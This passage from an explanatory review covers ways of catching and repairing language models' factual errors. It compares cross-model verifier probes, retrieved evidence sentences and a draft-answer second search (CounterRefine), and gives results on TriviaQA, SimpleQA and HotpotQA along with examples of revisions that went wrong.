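| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.879 | 0.85 |

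A verifier from another family did slightly better than one of similar size from the same family, but size mattered more. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weight for the verifier was 1, so the first model's own activity added nothing. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using a model that has learned more facts, which would help little if someone already uses the best model available.

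The cross-model probe also needs labelled training data and access to the verifier's internal activity, so it is a tool for developers rather than chat users. It can flag an answer but not correct it.

### Retrieved sentences

A document can both show that an answer is wrong and supply the right one. Tran tested this in *Not One Belief* on 441 errors from four open models. The errors had persisted when the question was repeated once, which is a weaker standard than 15 identical samples. Tran searched the documents that come with each TriviaQA question and put one sentence from them into the next message. The search used BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts mainly by the words they share with the question.

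| Sentence given to the model | Persistent errors repaired, by model |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked sentence | 22–27% |
| Highest-ranked sentence that contains the correct answer | 67–76% |
| Highest-ranked sentence that does not contain it | 2–12% |

The first row is low mainly because the search usually picked the wrong sentence. The highest-ranked sentence contained the answer for 111 of the 441 errors. The models corrected 90 of those 111, but only 20 of the other 330.

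A sentence on the right subject that doesn't contain the answer can also lead a model away from a correct answer. Tran gave such sentences to models that had answered a question correctly twice, and their accuracy on these questions fell from 100% to between 30% and 78%, depending on the model.

Showing the model only the sentences that contain the correct answer can reduce harm, but this filter works only if someone already has that answer. When Tran tried this with full passages, the harm rate for Llama-3-8B on trivia fell from 17.9% to 3.8%, and the net gain rose from 15.9 to 27.4 answers per 100 questions. When the filter looked for the model's own answer instead, the system repaired only 2% to 12% of errors. Such a filter tends to select passages that mention the wrong answer and discard those that could correct it.

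### Searching for evidence against a draft

Huang and Deng (2026), in *CounterRefine*, use the model's own answer differently, as a search term. A page that mentions a wrong candidate may also name the right one. Their system adds a second search to one that has already looked for evidence on the web:

1. The system searches for the question and drafts a short answer from the results.
2. It searches again, using the question together with the draft answer. For questions about people, places, dates and numbers, it also searches for the draft answer alone.
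3. A model reads all the evidence and decides whether to keep the draft or revise it.
4. A set of fixed rules rejects badly supported revisions. For example, a new date must share a year, a number or a month with the evidence that the model quotes.

The system was asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and its draft answer was Collin Roesler. The second search found a list of winners with Annick Bricaud for that year, and the system corrected its answer.

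On all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, the second search raised the share of correct answers from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. With Claude, the system corrected 180 answers, about 11.5% of those that were not correct, and replaced 8 correct answers with ones that were not, about 0.3% of those that were correct. By Lee's formula, if those rates stayed the same, accepting the system's revisions would improve accuracy for any model that starts below about 97%.

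The system's decision to keep an answer was only weak evidence that the answer was correct. Before the second search, 36% of the answers were not correct. The system revised only 5.6% of its answers, so it left most of the errors in place, and 33% or 34% of the answers it kept were still not correct. A revision was much stronger evidence that the draft had been wrong, with a likelihood ratio of at least 5.

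It is also unclear whether the gain comes from searching for the draft answer. Huang and Deng compared several versions of the system on 300 HotpotQA questions, which come with their own source paragraphs. With Claude, the full system got 76.0% exactly right, up from 70.0% without a second pass. A version that used only the original question in its second pass also got 76.0%, and one that simply reconsidered its answer got 74.7%. With GPT-5, simple reconsideration did slightly better than the full system. These differences are too small to rank the versions, but the results suggest that a second look can help when the model has been given evidence, and that the design of the second search may matter less. Huang and Deng did not run this comparison on SimpleQA, where the system has to find its own evidence.

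### What outside evidence still gets wrong

Most of the harmful revisions that Huang and Deng describe came from evidence about a slightly different fact. One question asked who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India in 1977. The draft correctly named the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed. The second search found text about the government behind the appointment, and the system changed its answer to the prime minister, Indira Gandhi. Another question asked when a Colombian municipality was founded, and the system replaced the correct year with the date the municipality was later legally established.

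The fixed rules cannot catch these mistakes, because the new answer does appear in the evidence. Matching words shows that a source mentions a name or a date, but someone still has to check that the source connects it to the right event. In a third case, the source seems to have been unreliable. A timeline gave the wrong year for the boxer Manny Pacquiao's wedding, and the system replaced the correct year with the wrong one.

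Outside sources can also repeat the model's mistake, which makes them a less independent check than they seem. If a misconception is common on the web, a model may have learned it there, and a search may find the same claim again. Similarly, thousands of invented references now appear in published papers, so a search for an invented title may find it in another paper's reference list. A user who wants to confirm that a work exists needs to find the work itself.
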